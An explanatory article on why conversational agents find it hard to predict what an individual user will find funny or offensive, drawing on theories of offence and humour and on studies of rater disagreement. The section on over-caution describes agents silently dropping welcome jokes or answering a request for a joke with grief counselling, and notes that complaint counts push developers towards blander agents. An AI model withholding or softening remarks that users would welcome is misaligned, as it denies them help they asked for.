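# Why it is hard for conversational agents to predict what an individual user will find funny or offensive

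## What does an agent have to predict before it makes a joke?

A conversational agent is a program that talks with people in ordinary language. Companies use these agents for customer service, teaching, coding and companionship. Most of them now run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. These agents can joke, tease and swear, but whether one should do so with a given person depends partly on how that person will react. Predicting one person's reaction is a different problem from predicting how people in general will react. Philosophers who write about offence, psychologists who study humour and computer scientists who collect ratings of jokes and insults have each worked on part of this problem.

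Suppose two users, Ruth and Owen, both ask an agent how long they should keep old tax records. The agent gives each of them a number of years and adds, "If you die sooner, they become somebody else's hobby." Owen swaps jokes about death with his friends most days. Ruth's father died three weeks ago, and she is asking because his papers cover her kitchen table, so the joke describes her own situation.

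Ruth and Owen sent the agent identical messages, but it would need to know different things about each of them to predict how they would take a joke. For Ruth, it would need to know about the death, when it happened and why she is asking her question. Those facts would not be enough, because some mourners joke about the dead more than anyone else in the family and are tired of being treated delicately. The agent would also need to know what kind of mourner Ruth is, and whether she would accept the same jokes from a program as from her brother. For Owen, it would need to know that he jokes about death at all, that he enjoys such jokes from software as well as from old friends, and that nothing has happened lately, such as a bad scan, to change his mind.

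Ruth and Owen each have many lines. A line is the point at which a person stops finding remarks about a given subject acceptable on a given occasion. Among friends, Owen accepts a wide range of remarks about death, but he may accept very few about his stammer.

### Funny, offended, inappropriate

Whether a joke "went down well" combines three judgements: whether the person finds it funny, whether it offends them, and whether they think it inappropriate in that setting. Each can be yes or no regardless of the other two, so there are eight possible combinations. The cases below are invented but plausible.

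| Funny? | Offended? | Inappropriate here? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Owen laughs at the tax line and sends back a worse one. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Owen laughs, but he had the screen up in front of a client. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A novelist asks for a roast of her book. The line about her favourite chapter makes her laugh and stings, and she did order a roast. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ruth laughs before she can stop herself, then feels that her father has become material. Funny, but I wish you hadn't. |
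| No | No | No | A pun falls flat in an idle chat about cheese. |
| No | No | Yes | A nurse checking a dose at three in the morning gets the same pun. |
| No | Yes | No | A comic wants jokes about religion for his act. One about his own church leaves him cold and sore, though it is the kind of thing he asked for. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ruth reads the tax line, does not smile, and closes the window. |

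A user who types "haha" has therefore answered at most one of the three questions. Emily McTernan, a political philosopher at University College London, argues in an interview for UCL Uncovering Politics' *Taking Offence* that a joke demands unusually much of its listeners, because the teller wants a laugh, withholding it is awkward, and laughing confirms to everyone present that the remark was fine. Some people laugh only to be polite. People are polite to software too, though the pressure to laugh is probably weaker when a program tells the joke and nobody else is in the room.

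Whether a joke is appropriate depends heavily on the occasion. Owen wouldn't have minded the tax joke an hour later, after the client had left. An agent that had learned only his taste in jokes, however perfectly, would still have told it in the meeting.

### Being offended and being offensive

If a joke offends Ruth, that is a fact about her. Calling the joke offensive means claiming that offence at it would be warranted, which people can debate without asking Ruth anything. Everyday speech blurs the difference between someone being offended and a joke being offensive, which makes it harder to build a system that predicts either.

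The best-known philosophical treatment of offence comes from legal theory. Feinberg (1988) devoted a volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, titled *Offense to Others*, to when the law may prohibit conduct because it offends. He defined offence broadly, as a "miscellany of universally disliked mental states" (quoted in Liu 2021, *Toward a Theory of Offense*) that includes passing annoyance, disgust, embarrassment and anxiety. On Simpson's reading in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (2018), these states all seize a person's attention, and nobody can be in one without feeling it. A person can, by contrast, suffer harm without knowing it.

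Feeling offended is not enough to justify legal intervention. Liu points out that Feinberg's legal notion covers only offence caused by wrongful conduct. According to Simpson, Feinberg gave less weight to such offences if they were mild, easy to avoid or voluntarily encountered, and he allowed the value of the offending act to outweigh them. His test cases are passengers on a public bus who eat vomit or mutilate a corpse in front of someone travelling to an important appointment. Hardly any chatbot joke would justify legal intervention by that measure, since the user can close the window, but a developer has to care about reactions far too small for the law.

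McTernan's book *On Taking Offence* (2023) is about those small reactions. *Should I get angry* (Bennett, 2024) sets out McTernan's definition. A person takes offence when she perceives (or believes, or judges) that an act is an affront to her social standing as she sees it, feels estranged from whoever did it, if only for a moment, and tends as a result towards acts that express withdrawal. Offence is hard for an agent to predict on this account because standing includes whatever people take to be valuable about themselves, so the agent has to predict what one person is proud of. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended?* (2024), McTernan names moral commitments, career and religion as areas where people feel a slight especially deeply.

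On Liu's rival account, to feel offended is to judge that somebody has violated a norm one endorses. He gives an example from his own life. On Saint Patrick's Day a drunken student asked for his name, heard a Chinese one, bowed and said "Konichiwa". Liu was slightly offended because the student acted as if it made no difference whether he was Chinese or Japanese. A filter for offensive language would find nothing offensive in this ordinary Japanese greeting, because the offense depended on a fact about the listener, which the student had just heard.

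The two accounts differ on whether a program can offend at all. According to Bennett, McTernan holds that offence requires an existing relationship from which one can be estranged, and a sceptic could say that nobody has that kind of relationship with a tax assistant. Liu's account applies to programs more easily because it requires only a norm and a judgement that somebody broke it. In any case, users may take offence at the company that released the program rather than at the program itself. The dispute matters less for prediction than it seems, because a user who feels slighted by an agent will act on that feeling whether or not a philosopher would call it offence.

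A person's reaction does not determine whether something is offensive. Liu gives the example of white supremacists, who may have been sincerely offended by the civil rights movement. Their offence does not deserve the same weight as that of people who suffer discrimination, and Liu holds that offence is apt only if the violated norm could hold universally. A slur is also still offensive when its target feels nothing, perhaps because, as a contributor to AskPhilosophers suggests, he has grown used to it or pities the speaker.

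So an agent might tell a joke that is harmless by any fair standard and still mispredict how Ruth will react. Nor does a user's enjoyment of a racist joke settle whether the agent should tell it. On UCL Uncovering Politics, McTernan argues that such a joke may be worse than a plain statement with the same content, because the laugh helps make the belief acceptable. What follows covers only the narrower question of how a particular user will react.

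### Giving offence and over-caution

An agent that misjudges a user's limits can either give offence, by making a remark the user does not accept, or be over-cautious, by withholding or softening a remark the user would have welcomed. The tax joke offends Ruth, but leaving it out is over-cautious with Owen, so any single policy for both of them fails one.

Giving offence leaves evidence. In the talk that Harvard Gazette covered, McTernan began with a professor who told a conference of science journalists in South Korea about his "trouble with girls": they fall in love with you, you fall in love with them, and they cry when you criticise them. Social media users widely condemned the joke. They had a sentence to quote, a speaker to blame and, as usual in such cases, an apology to criticise. McTernan thinks the apology often makes things worse. If the offence was a slight to somebody's standing,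 "I didn't mean it" shows that the speaker has not understood the slight, and it shifts the blame to the listener for mishearing. *On Giving and Taking Offence* (McTernan, 2024), the handout for that talk, also lists "only joking" among the dubious apologies. An agent that gives offence and then says it was being playful is likely to repeat the mistake.

Over-caution is hard to notice when an agent silently leaves out a joke. If it drops the line about hobbies, Owen still gets the correct number of years, and he cannot complain about a joke he never saw. After some months he may notice that the agent is dull, but no single reply is at fault, and he will probably assume that software is just like that. He can see the over-caution if he asks outright for a joke about death and gets a paragraph about grief counselling. Developers know about this visible kind. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes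 the character Anthropic wants its models to have, rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. But the passage concerns help and advice in general, and even a developer who took it seriously would miss the jokes an agent leaves out.

Users do not report all offence. McTernan describes small signals, such as a raised eyebrow or an awkward pause. In an example from the notes to the Prindle Institute's *Taking Offense with Emily McTernan*, a colleague jokes about people with disabilities, and the listener rolls her eyes and keeps her arms crossed for the rest of the meeting. None of this reaches a program that receives only typed text. Offended people do not always withdraw, however. Bennett objects to McTernan's definition by describing a man in a pub who takes offence at a stare and confronts the person who stared. Some offended users will swear at the agent, and others will just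 stop typing, which is also what satisfied users do. Still, a developer who counts complaints will see some of the offence but almost none of the cases where the agent was too cautious, and so will have a steady reason to make it blander.

### What the agent has to go on

An agent has some of the information it uses to answer Ruth's question before she types it. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more likely. With enough text, the model learns a good deal about how people in general use and react to jokes, such as which ones they tell at funerals and which ones start arguments.

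Developers add human judgements to this. The judgements come from annotators, people whom a researcher or company pays or asks to rate texts, for instance for funniness or offensiveness. Several annotators usually rate each text, but developers commonly keep only the most frequent verdict, called the majority label. Suppose that five annotators read the tax line, and three find it acceptable while two find it offensive. The label is "not offensive", and a system that learns from it does not learn that two people were offended. If those five were typical of the agent's users, an agent that relied on the label would offend two users in five and count every one of those jokes as correct. Predicting how one particular person would rate the line is called individual-level prediction, and it requires the separate ratings, which are lost when only the majority label is kept.

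Preference training uses comparisons instead of labels. People look at two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers typically use many such choices to fit a second model that scores any reply roughly as those people would, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Some methods skip the scoring model and learn from the choices directly. A comparison can in principle expose over-caution, since the rater sees the dull reply next to the funny one. But the rater, not Owen, makes the choice, and a rater who prefers the safe reply pushes the agent towards safe replies for every user.

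An agent can normally learn about a particular user from four sources: the current conversation, any memory the product has stored from earlier ones, settings in which the user has asked for a certain tone, and instructions from the operator, the business that has built its service on the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the instructions of an application's developer above the user's and notes that the user typically cannot see them. It also notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. The cut could remove a passing remark about a funeral from two hundred messages earlier. An agent that a business reaches through OpenAI's programming interface may not be able to tell whether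 there is an end user separate from the developer.

An agent falls back on a default behavior when nothing about the user or the setting indicates that it should act differently. OpenAI lets context override some defaults without an explicit request. For example, its models avoid swearing by default, but a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it, and a user's history can have the same effect.

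Ruth and Owen, who have each typed one question about tax records, have told the agent much less about the humor they want than a user who asks it to play a pirate. Stored memory would help if Ruth had mentioned her father in an earlier conversation, or if Owen had joked with the agent the way he jokes with his friends. If the operator is an accountancy firm that has asked for a professional tone, the agent won't make the joke to either of them. That avoids upsetting Ruth, but Owen unknowingly misses a joke he might have enjoyed.

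## Why does the same joke amuse one person and offend another?

The tax joke breaks a rule that most people hold in some form, that you don't make light of someone's death. Ruth and Owen both know the rule, but Veatch (1998) argued in *A Theory of Humor* that a listener's reaction depends on how much she cares about whatever a joke violates. He set three conditions for finding a situation funny. The listener must see it as a violation of how she feels things ought to be, she must also see it as normal or at least acceptable, and she must hold both views at once, because alarm followed by reassurance produces relief rather than amusement. He claimed that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient.

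Veatch meant "violation" broadly. People who care about language can experience a pun as a small violation of good order, which is why, in his experience, bookish people laugh at puns and others don't see what's funny. If listeners are equally sure that things are all right and differ only in how attached they are to the broken rule, his theory predicts three outcomes.

| Attachment to the broken rule | Sees the point? | Takes offence? | Finds it funny? |
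|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row rests on the assumption that a strong feeling can displace a weaker one. A strongly attached listener can't keep in mind that everything is fine, so she sees only the violation. Whether she is amused or offended therefore depends on the relative strength of the two views. Veatch allowed that even a serious violation can be funny if someone tells the joke well enough or the listener feels the teller is "safe".

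A listener may call a joke "not funny" because they felt nothing or because it hurt them. An agent that gets no laugh would need a sharper joke in the first case and a gentler one, or none, in the second.

Veatch also described a woman he knew who enjoyed a sick joke about a baby and an electric fan until she had a baby of her own and watched it toddle towards a fan. She presumably disapproved of harm to babies all along, but her emotional involvement had changed. A questionnaire about her principles might have produced the same answers before and after the birth.

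### Churchgoers and a Hummer

Veatch supported his theory mostly with observations like this one. In *Benign Violations* (2010), McGraw and Warren tested a version of his theory in five experiments. In their benign violation theory, people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at once. They proposed that a violation can seem harmless because another norm permits it, because the person is only weakly committed to the norm it breaks, or because it feels remote.

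In one experiment, 73 people on a university campus read about a man whose dying father had told him to do whatever he wished with the father's ashes. In one version the son buries the ashes, and in the other he snorts them. A research assistant watched for smiles and laughter without knowing which version each person was reading. The snorting version amused 32% of its readers, and the burial version amused 8%. Amusement was more common among people who said they could see the son's behaviour as both wrong and not wrong (44%) than among those who saw it only one way (13%).

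In the experiment on commitment, 80 undergraduates read that either a church or a credit union was raffling off a Hummer, a large and expensive car, to recruit members. The researchers assumed that students who attended church would care more about its sanctity. Among the 39 who read about the church, 92% of non-churchgoers were amused, compared with 62% of churchgoers. The counts implied by these percentages are 12 of 13 and 16 of 26.

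The difference is in the direction Veatch predicted, but it would be a poor way to predict any single student's reaction. An agent that withheld the story from churchgoers would have been over-cautious with 16 of the 26. Church attendance is also only a rough proxy for commitment. The credit union's raffle was supposed to break no norm, but it amused 56% of the people who read about it. McGraw and Warren suspect that they were laughing at the word "Hummer", which is also slang for a sexual act.

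The churchgoers and non-churchgoers reported disgust at almost the same rate, 65% and 69%. Nearly half of all who read about the church were both disgusted and amused, a combination missing from Veatch's table. Disgust at a raffle is not quite the same as taking offence, but the result suggests that people often find something funny despite a strong negative feeling, as Ruth does when she laughs at the tax joke and wishes she hadn't.

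### Distance

If a violation has to feel harmless to be funny, distance should make a serious one funnier, and comedians have long said that tragedy plus time makes comedy. *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?* (McGraw, Warren and colleagues, 2012) argued that distance helps only with serious violations, because mild ones are already harmless and distance removes what little threat they had.

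Of 87 students asked whether being hit by a car would be funnier if it had happened yesterday or five years ago, 99% chose five years ago. For a stubbed toe, 18% did. Another 90 students read an online exchange in which a young woman discovers that her text messages to a relief fund for Haiti have been costing her money. When she had lost $1,880, students found the exchange funnier if they imagined her as a stranger (2.65 on a scale from 0 to 5) than as a friend (2.18). When she had lost $50, they found it funnier if they imagined her as a friend (2.69 against 2.00).

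Two further experiments used photographs of a man with a finger poking out of his eye socket and a man with a frozen beard. The frozen beard was reliably funnier when it seemed real or near. The finger was funnier when it seemed fake or far away, but neither difference was statistically significant. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker for severe violations, which are the ones an agent should be careful with. The experiments also measured only how funny participants found things, not whether they took offence.

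The results are evidence against having a cautious agent joke only about things remote from the user. A typo Owen made a minute ago is better material than one a stranger made in 2019. The theory predicts that Ruth may find the tax joke funny as her loss recedes, but it doesn't predict how many months that will take, and some mourners never find such jokes funny.

### Objections to the theory

Critics can accuse Veatch's theory of circularity. If the only sign of Ruth's strong attachment is that she took offence, her attachment can't explain the offence. Veatch replied that observers can often establish attachment separately, for example from what a person has said publicly about sexism, or from how long ago an embarrassing event took place. McGraw and Warren did the same by asking about church attendance. That is a fair answer for a scientist, who can pick cases where separate evidence exists,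 but an agent can't pick its cases, and for most norms it would have to tell the joke to learn how attached the user is.

Some harmless violations aren't funny. A driver who overstays a parking meter by two minutes on an empty street breaks a rule and hurts nobody, but she doesn't laugh. Veatch accepted that a single unfunny case meeting all his conditions would refute the theory. A defender could say that the driver doesn't care about the parking rule, so for her there is no violation, but then the only evidence of what she cares about is again that she didn't laugh.

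The main rival theory is that humour comes from incongruity, roughly a mismatch between what people expect and what they get. Warren and McGraw (2016), in *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not*, acknowledge that most scholars hold this view, but object that the literature defines incongruity in at least four different ways, none of which separates funny experiences from unfunny ones. Accidentally killing a loved one, for example, is incongruous but not funny. Some incongruity theorists add that the listener must resolve the mismatch, as when a reader of a cartoon works out that a dog has misheard the command "sit!" Warren, in *Humor is more (and less) than incongruity*, answers that people laugh at tickling and pranks, where there is little to resolve. Even if incongruity explains humour in general, it alone gives an agent no reason to expect Ruth and Owen to react differently,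 since the joke departs from the expected answer equally for both.

McGraw and colleagues concede that their results on distance also fit an older theory by Daniel Berlyne, in which humour peaks at a moderate level of arousal. They add that researchers have largely abandoned that theory, partly because some experiments found that funniness keeps rising with arousal. The Philosopher's *On Humour* (2018) objects that benign violation is very often a theory of the offence in humour rather than of humour itself. That would be a serious fault in a theory of comedy, but it matters less here because an agent needs to predict offence whether or not it can define comedy.

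### Why the funnier joke is riskier

If the violation is part of what makes a joke funny, an agent cannot remove the risk of offence without making the joke less funny. The philosopher Berys Gaut describes a view on which a joke's cruelty is sometimes what makes it irresistible, so that removing the cruelty removes the humour. There is some experimental support for this. McGraw and Warren cite a 1983 paper by McCauley and colleagues whose title is also its finding, "More aggressive cartoons are funnier".

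To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Owen's sense that a joke is all right has a strength of 5. He laughs at violations that feel weaker than 5, finds the stronger of these funnier, and takes offence at any that feel stronger than 5. The agent predicts that a pun will feel like a 1 and the tax joke like a 4, so it tells the tax joke. But Owen had a bad scan on Monday, and the violation in a joke about death now feels twice as strong to him as the agent predicts. The tax joke feels like an 8 and offends him. If the agent had underestimated the pun by the same factor, the pun would have felt like a 2, and Owen would have found it slightly funnier than predicted.

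Nobody has measured such strengths, and the churchgoers who were both amused and disgusted show that real reactions overlap more than this. The arithmetic still explains why an agent needs to know a person better the funnier it tries to be. An agent can misjudge a listener badly and still choose an acceptable pun, but the best joke about death that Owen would accept leaves almost no room for error. The agent has to estimate his attachment without observing it directly, and that attachment may have changed that day.

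### Targets, styles and moral values

According to the disposition theory of Dolf Zillmann and Joanne Cantor, two researchers on media and emotion, people enjoy a joke that belittles someone more if they dislike the victim and less if they like him. This fits benign violation theory reasonably well, since the humiliation of someone you dislike may seem acceptable. McGraw and colleagues cite a 1934 study by Wolff, Smith and Murray in which people found disparaging sexist jokes funnier if the jokes did not personally affect them. The study only partly supports disposition theory, because whether people belong to a group is only a rough guide to whether they like it.

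Under disposition theory, an agent would need to know each user's attitude to every possible target of a joke. Owen might enjoy a joke about landlords because his own kept his deposit, while his neighbour, who rents out a flat, might not. These attitudes could also change, as Owen's might if he got his deposit back.

People also differ in the kinds of humour they use. A 2003 questionnaire by the psychologist Rod Martin and colleagues distinguishes four styles. Affiliative humour amuses other people and brings them closer, self-enhancing humour keeps up one's own spirits, aggressive humour teases or ridicules, and self-defeating humour wins favour by belittling oneself. The questionnaire concerns how people use humour, but someone who often teases her friends may hate being teased. There is less evidence about how listeners differ. *Humor Style Drives Laughter, Topic Shapes Acceptability*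 (Velentza and Bosser, 2026) cites an experiment by Mirnig and colleagues in which people's preference between a robot that mocked itself and one that enjoyed others' misfortunes varied with traits such as neuroticism and openness.

Moral values might seem the closest available measure of Veatch's attachments. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries each rate 40 social media comments for offensiveness. The same people then responded to 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. The researchers used these responses to sort them into six clusters, then compared how much members of each cluster agreed with one another and with everyone else about the comments.

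These values do not settle what people find offensive, since people agreed clearly more with members of their own cluster than with outsiders in only one of the six clusters, where the ratio of inside to outside agreement was 1.46. In four clusters the ratio was close to 1, so knowing that two people shared a moral profile barely helped predict whether they would agree. In the last cluster, made up of people who endorsed the moral statements least, the ratio was 0.75, so they agreed with one another less than with outsiders.

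These were comments rather than jokes, and the researchers had chosen half of them because they were likely to divide people. The questionnaire is also very general, whereas Veatch's theory concerns attachment to the particular thing that a joke violates. For example, a person who cares a great deal about purity can still laugh when someone burps.

### Sixteen students and a robot

Velentza and Bosser's experiment separated a joke's style from its subject. A humanoid robot called Navel told eight jokes to 16 engineering students, aged 23 to 25, in a classroom in France. The jokes included one for each combination of Martin's four styles and two subjects, classmates and French politics. The researchers chose them from a larger set they had generated with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. After each joke, the students wrote down whether it was funny and whether it was appropriate.

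A joke's style affected how funny students found it. On average, they found 61% of the aggressive jokes funny, 52% of the self-enhancing, 48% of the affiliative and 39% of the self-defeating. A joke's subject had no detectable effect on funniness, but it did affect appropriateness. Students judged 68% of the political jokes appropriate, compared with 81% of all the jokes. Style also had some effect on appropriateness, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.043, compared with 0.002 for subject).

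If this held generally, an agent could choose a joke's subject mainly to avoid offence and its style mainly to amuse. But the study used only two jokes per style, so one good aggressive joke could account for much of the result. The paper also reports that affiliative jokes were significantly funnier than self-enhancing ones, although its own averages show the opposite. Velentza and Bosser cite a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues in which self-defeating humour improved the ratings of a robot's jokes, but here it came last. All these figures are averages over a class, so an agent can't use them to predict which student will mind.

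Before generating any jokes about classmates, the researchers held a workshop where the students recalled funny moments and habits that the group already joked about, and the people concerned confirmed that they found this acceptable. This probably helps explain why the students then judged the jokes about classmates more appropriate than the political ones. A conversational agent seldom gets such permission before it teases someone.

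### Who is telling it

Veatch's remark about a teller who feels safe applies especially to jokes about groups. Suppose a friend who also stammers jokes about stammering to Owen. Owen knows that the friend has been through the same kind of phone calls and is mocking himself as well. If a fluent colleague tells the same joke, Owen has to wonder whether the colleague is laughing at him. The joke is no more of a violation than before, but Owen has less reason to think it harmless. Velentza and Bosser cite a finding by Morisseau and colleagues (2017) that people judge jokes differently when they regard the teller as a member of their own group.

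In *You Must Be Joking!*, a conceptual paper, Kant and Norman (2019) argue that benign violation theory must also take power into account. They assume that power influences the social distance between teller and listener, and argue that unequal power may therefore explain some disagreements about what is funny. Their argument suggests that a user's reaction to an agent's joke depends partly on who operates the agent. Ruth might laugh at a joke about debt from a program she uses for recipes but be offended by the same joke from the bank that is considering her loan.

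An agent has no stammer, church or dead father, so it can't make any of these jokes as an insider without lying. It can joke about being a program and about its own mistakes. However, according to research by Yang and colleagues that Velentza and Bosser review, humour after a robot's failure can soften people's reaction when the failure is small but may add to their frustration or distrust when it is severe.

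An agent may not always be at a disadvantage because it is an outsider to every group. Velentza and Bosser also cite a 2016 study by Tay and colleagues, which found that a humorous robot can lessen people's disgust at disparaging jokes. Perhaps listeners find the jokes more acceptable because they assume that a machine bears them no ill will. Even then, McTernan's worry that laughter helps spread the belief behind a racist joke would remain.

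The cleanest way to test how much the speaker matters is to give people the same joke and tell some of them that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. The closest evidence that Velentza and Bosser review concerns funniness rather than offence. Joshi (2025) found that people can rate AI jokes about as highly as human ones, particularly when they don't know the source. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) found that people's brain responses differed depending on whether they believed humour came from an AI or a person, even though they rated both similarly funny. Similar funniness ratings don't show whether someone who stammers would take more offence at a joke about their stammer from a program than from a stranger.

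## How much do people differ, and how stable are their lines?

Even when people hear the same joke from the same teller, they disagree about it in more than one way. Suppose that Ruth, Owen and a third user, Priya, rate three jokes for offence from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme): the tax joke about death, one about stammering and one about landlords.

| | Death | Stammering | Landlords | Person's average |
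|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Owen | 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Priya | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Joke's average | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Each rating is the sum of the joke's average, the person's overall strictness and a leftover. Strictness is the person's average minus the overall average of 3, so Ruth and Owen each get +1 and Priya gets −2. The leftover is the person's reaction to that particular joke. The death joke's average is 3, so Ruth's strictness predicts a rating of 3 + 1 = 4, but she rates it 8, which leaves +4.

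| Leftover | Death | Stammering | Landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | +4 | −3 | −1 |
| Owen | −3 | +4 | −1 |
| Priya | −1 | −1 | +2 |

All three people gave the landlord joke a 2, but Priya gets a +2 because a 2 is high for someone who objects to so little.

Suppose a developer gives each user a single "sensitivity" score. The score works fairly well for Priya, who rates everything low. Ruth and Owen get the same score, so the agent predicts 4, 5 and 3 for both of them. If it tells any joke with a predicted rating below 4.5, it tells them both the death joke and withholds the stammering joke from both. That suits Owen, but Ruth rates the death joke 8 and the stammering joke 2. A different cutoff wouldn't help, because any rule that uses only the joke and the score treats Ruth and Owen alike.

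Statisticians compare the size of such parts by squaring the deviations and adding them up. In this example, differences between jokes make up 7% of the variation, strictness 22% and the leftovers 71%. The leftovers are large here by design, but some evidence suggests they matter in real ratings too. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of annotators' characteristics and the language of the texts they labelled, concludes that variation may depend more on individual differences over certain items than on annotators' characteristics or the items alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, use a related split that replaces strictness with a shift for the person's demographic profile. They found that no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people judging the same text.

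### How often people disagree

For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five native speakers from the United States label each of 10,753 English tweets as offensive or not offensive. The tweets were about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement.

| Verdict of the five annotators | Share of tweets |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0, not offensive | 34% |
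| 4 to 1, not offensive | 19% |
| 3 to 2, not offensive | 16% |
| 3 to 2, offensive | 13% |
| 4 to 1, offensive | 10% |
| 5 to 0, offensive | 8% |

All five annotators agreed on about 42% of the tweets (the paper's text gives 43%), and they split three to two on about 28%. At least one objected to 66% of the tweets, but all five objected to only about one in eight of those.

Ordinary tweets would probably divide people less than the ones in this sample. Five automatic classifiers all agreed on 92% of a much larger collection, but the researchers took only a third of their sample from those tweets. They also discarded work from annotators who failed on clear examples, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. This check may, however, have removed a few people with unusual but sincere views.

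The researchers found that many of the tweets that had split annotators three to two lacked context. One was "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!" Annotators who imagined different situations were in effect judging different remarks. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists ambiguous texts and uncertain annotators as sources of variation alongside genuine disagreement. Some of this ambiguity would disappear in a conversation, because the user has seen what came before the joke.

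Five people are also too few to show how divided the public is about one text. Suppose 20% of people would call a joke offensive. A random panel of five would split three to two about 26% of the time, which would make the joke look more divisive than it is. The panel would be unanimous about 33% of the time, and a developer would then see no sign that one person in five objects.

Larger panels reduce this problem. *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. In one part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of 104 of them after quality checks. In another part, 60 to 70 people from India and the United States rated each of 990 conversations. The raters judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe, which included misinformation and political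 statements as well as harm and bias. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one conversation in which the user has just confirmed that they are fine, and the chatbot gives a reply that a rater could read as kind or sulky, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024) summarises a talk in which Aroyo described an experiment of the same size, with 123 raters and 350 conversations. The full group split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on about 20% of the conversations. With 20 to 50 raters, between 35% and 23% looked ambiguous, and with fewer than 20, around 40% or more did. Some of the apparent division therefore came from using small panels. People had written the conversations to provoke the chatbot, so everyday chat is probably less divisive.

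In three collections of ratings, DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN, Wang and colleagues found that two people judging the same text agreed 63% to 71% of the time. The vote counts for Leonardelli's tweets imply a similar figure, 71%. Much of that agreement could be chance, since about 34% of the votes on those tweets were for "offensive", and two people voting at random in those proportions would agree 55% of the time.

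### Funny and offensive on the same texts

Few datasets record both amusement and offence. One that does comes from HaHackathon, a 2021 competition in predicting reactions to jokes, which *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021) describes. The organisers, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, had 20 Americans aged 18 to 70 rate each of 8,000 tweets and 2,000 texts from a collection of short jokes. The annotators said whether a text was meant to be funny and, if so, rated how funny it was from 1 to 5. They also rated how offensive it was in general and said whether it offended them personally.

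The organisers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. People agreed fairly well on whether a text was meant to be funny (0.736), less on general offence (0.518) and very little on how funny the text was (0.124).

If the calculation treated the ratings as evenly spaced, as researchers often do, alpha is roughly the share of variation that lies between texts, and shared judgments of how funny each text is account for about 12% of the variation in the ratings. The other 88% comes from differences in how generously people rate jokes overall, differences in their taste for particular jokes, and noise. The competition's figures don't show how much of that 88% is personal taste.

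The two figures cover different sets of texts, so they don't show that people agree four times as much about offence as about funniness. The offence figure covers all 10,000 texts, including many tweets that hardly anyone minded, which raise alpha because they are easy to agree on. The funniness figure covers only texts that annotators recognised as jokes. For the question about general offence, annotators also had to consider whether a text targeted a group or would offend a large number of people. Ruth and Owen could therefore both say that most people would accept the tax joke, even though only Owen accepts it himself.

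Averaged over annotators, funnier texts were rated slightly less offensive. The overall correlation was −0.156, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. It was −0.42 for the short jokes and −0.03 for the tweets, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. The organisers had chosen half the short jokes because they mocked a group, whereas most of the tweets drew almost no offence, leaving little variation in offence to correlate with funniness.

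Average ratings describe texts rather than people, so individual ratings are closer to what an agent needs. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022) analysed 121,622 individual ratings in *Don't Take it Personally*. Funniness correlated at −0.13 with general offence and −0.19 with personal offence, so on average a person's amusement at a joke only weakly predicted whether it had offended them. These figures pool all the annotators, and the link may be much stronger for some people. The weak correlations fit the churchgoers who were both amused and disgusted by the Hummer raffle. General and personal offence correlated at 0.60, so annotators often distinguished between what would offend people in general and what offended them personally.

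HaHackathon also tested whether programs could identify jokes that divide people, defined as those whose funniness ratings varied more than usual. The leading team on the main measure classified 49% of the test jokes correctly. Five other teams got exactly the scores a program would get by calling every joke divisive, which was right 45% of the time. By contrast, the best system for telling jokes from other texts was 98% accurate. The teams used language models from 2021 or earlier, and current models may do better.

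The same split between amusement and anger appears outside paid rating tasks. *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues, 2023) examined Facebook posts that averaged 862 reactions each. Of the 100 posts with the most evenly divided reactions, 26 were about Donald Trump, and most of the reactions to those were "like", "haha" or "angry". Facebook lets each user choose only one reaction to a post, so the data can't show how many people were amused and angry at once.

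### Asking the same person twice

Owen's leftover of +4 for the stammering joke could reflect a lasting dislike of such jokes or just a bad day. Researchers can't tell which from a single rating, so they have to ask him again. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) illustrates this with ice cream. Two people may name different favourite flavours, but each should name the same one when asked again.

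Language researchers rarely check whether people's labels stay the same over time. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. They then had 16 people label 50 of Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets twice, two weeks apart. They chose tweets that the original annotators had disagreed about. On average, a person gave a tweet the same label both times in 74.4% of cases, while two different people agreed in 68.3%. A person's first label predicted their second only slightly better than another person's label did.

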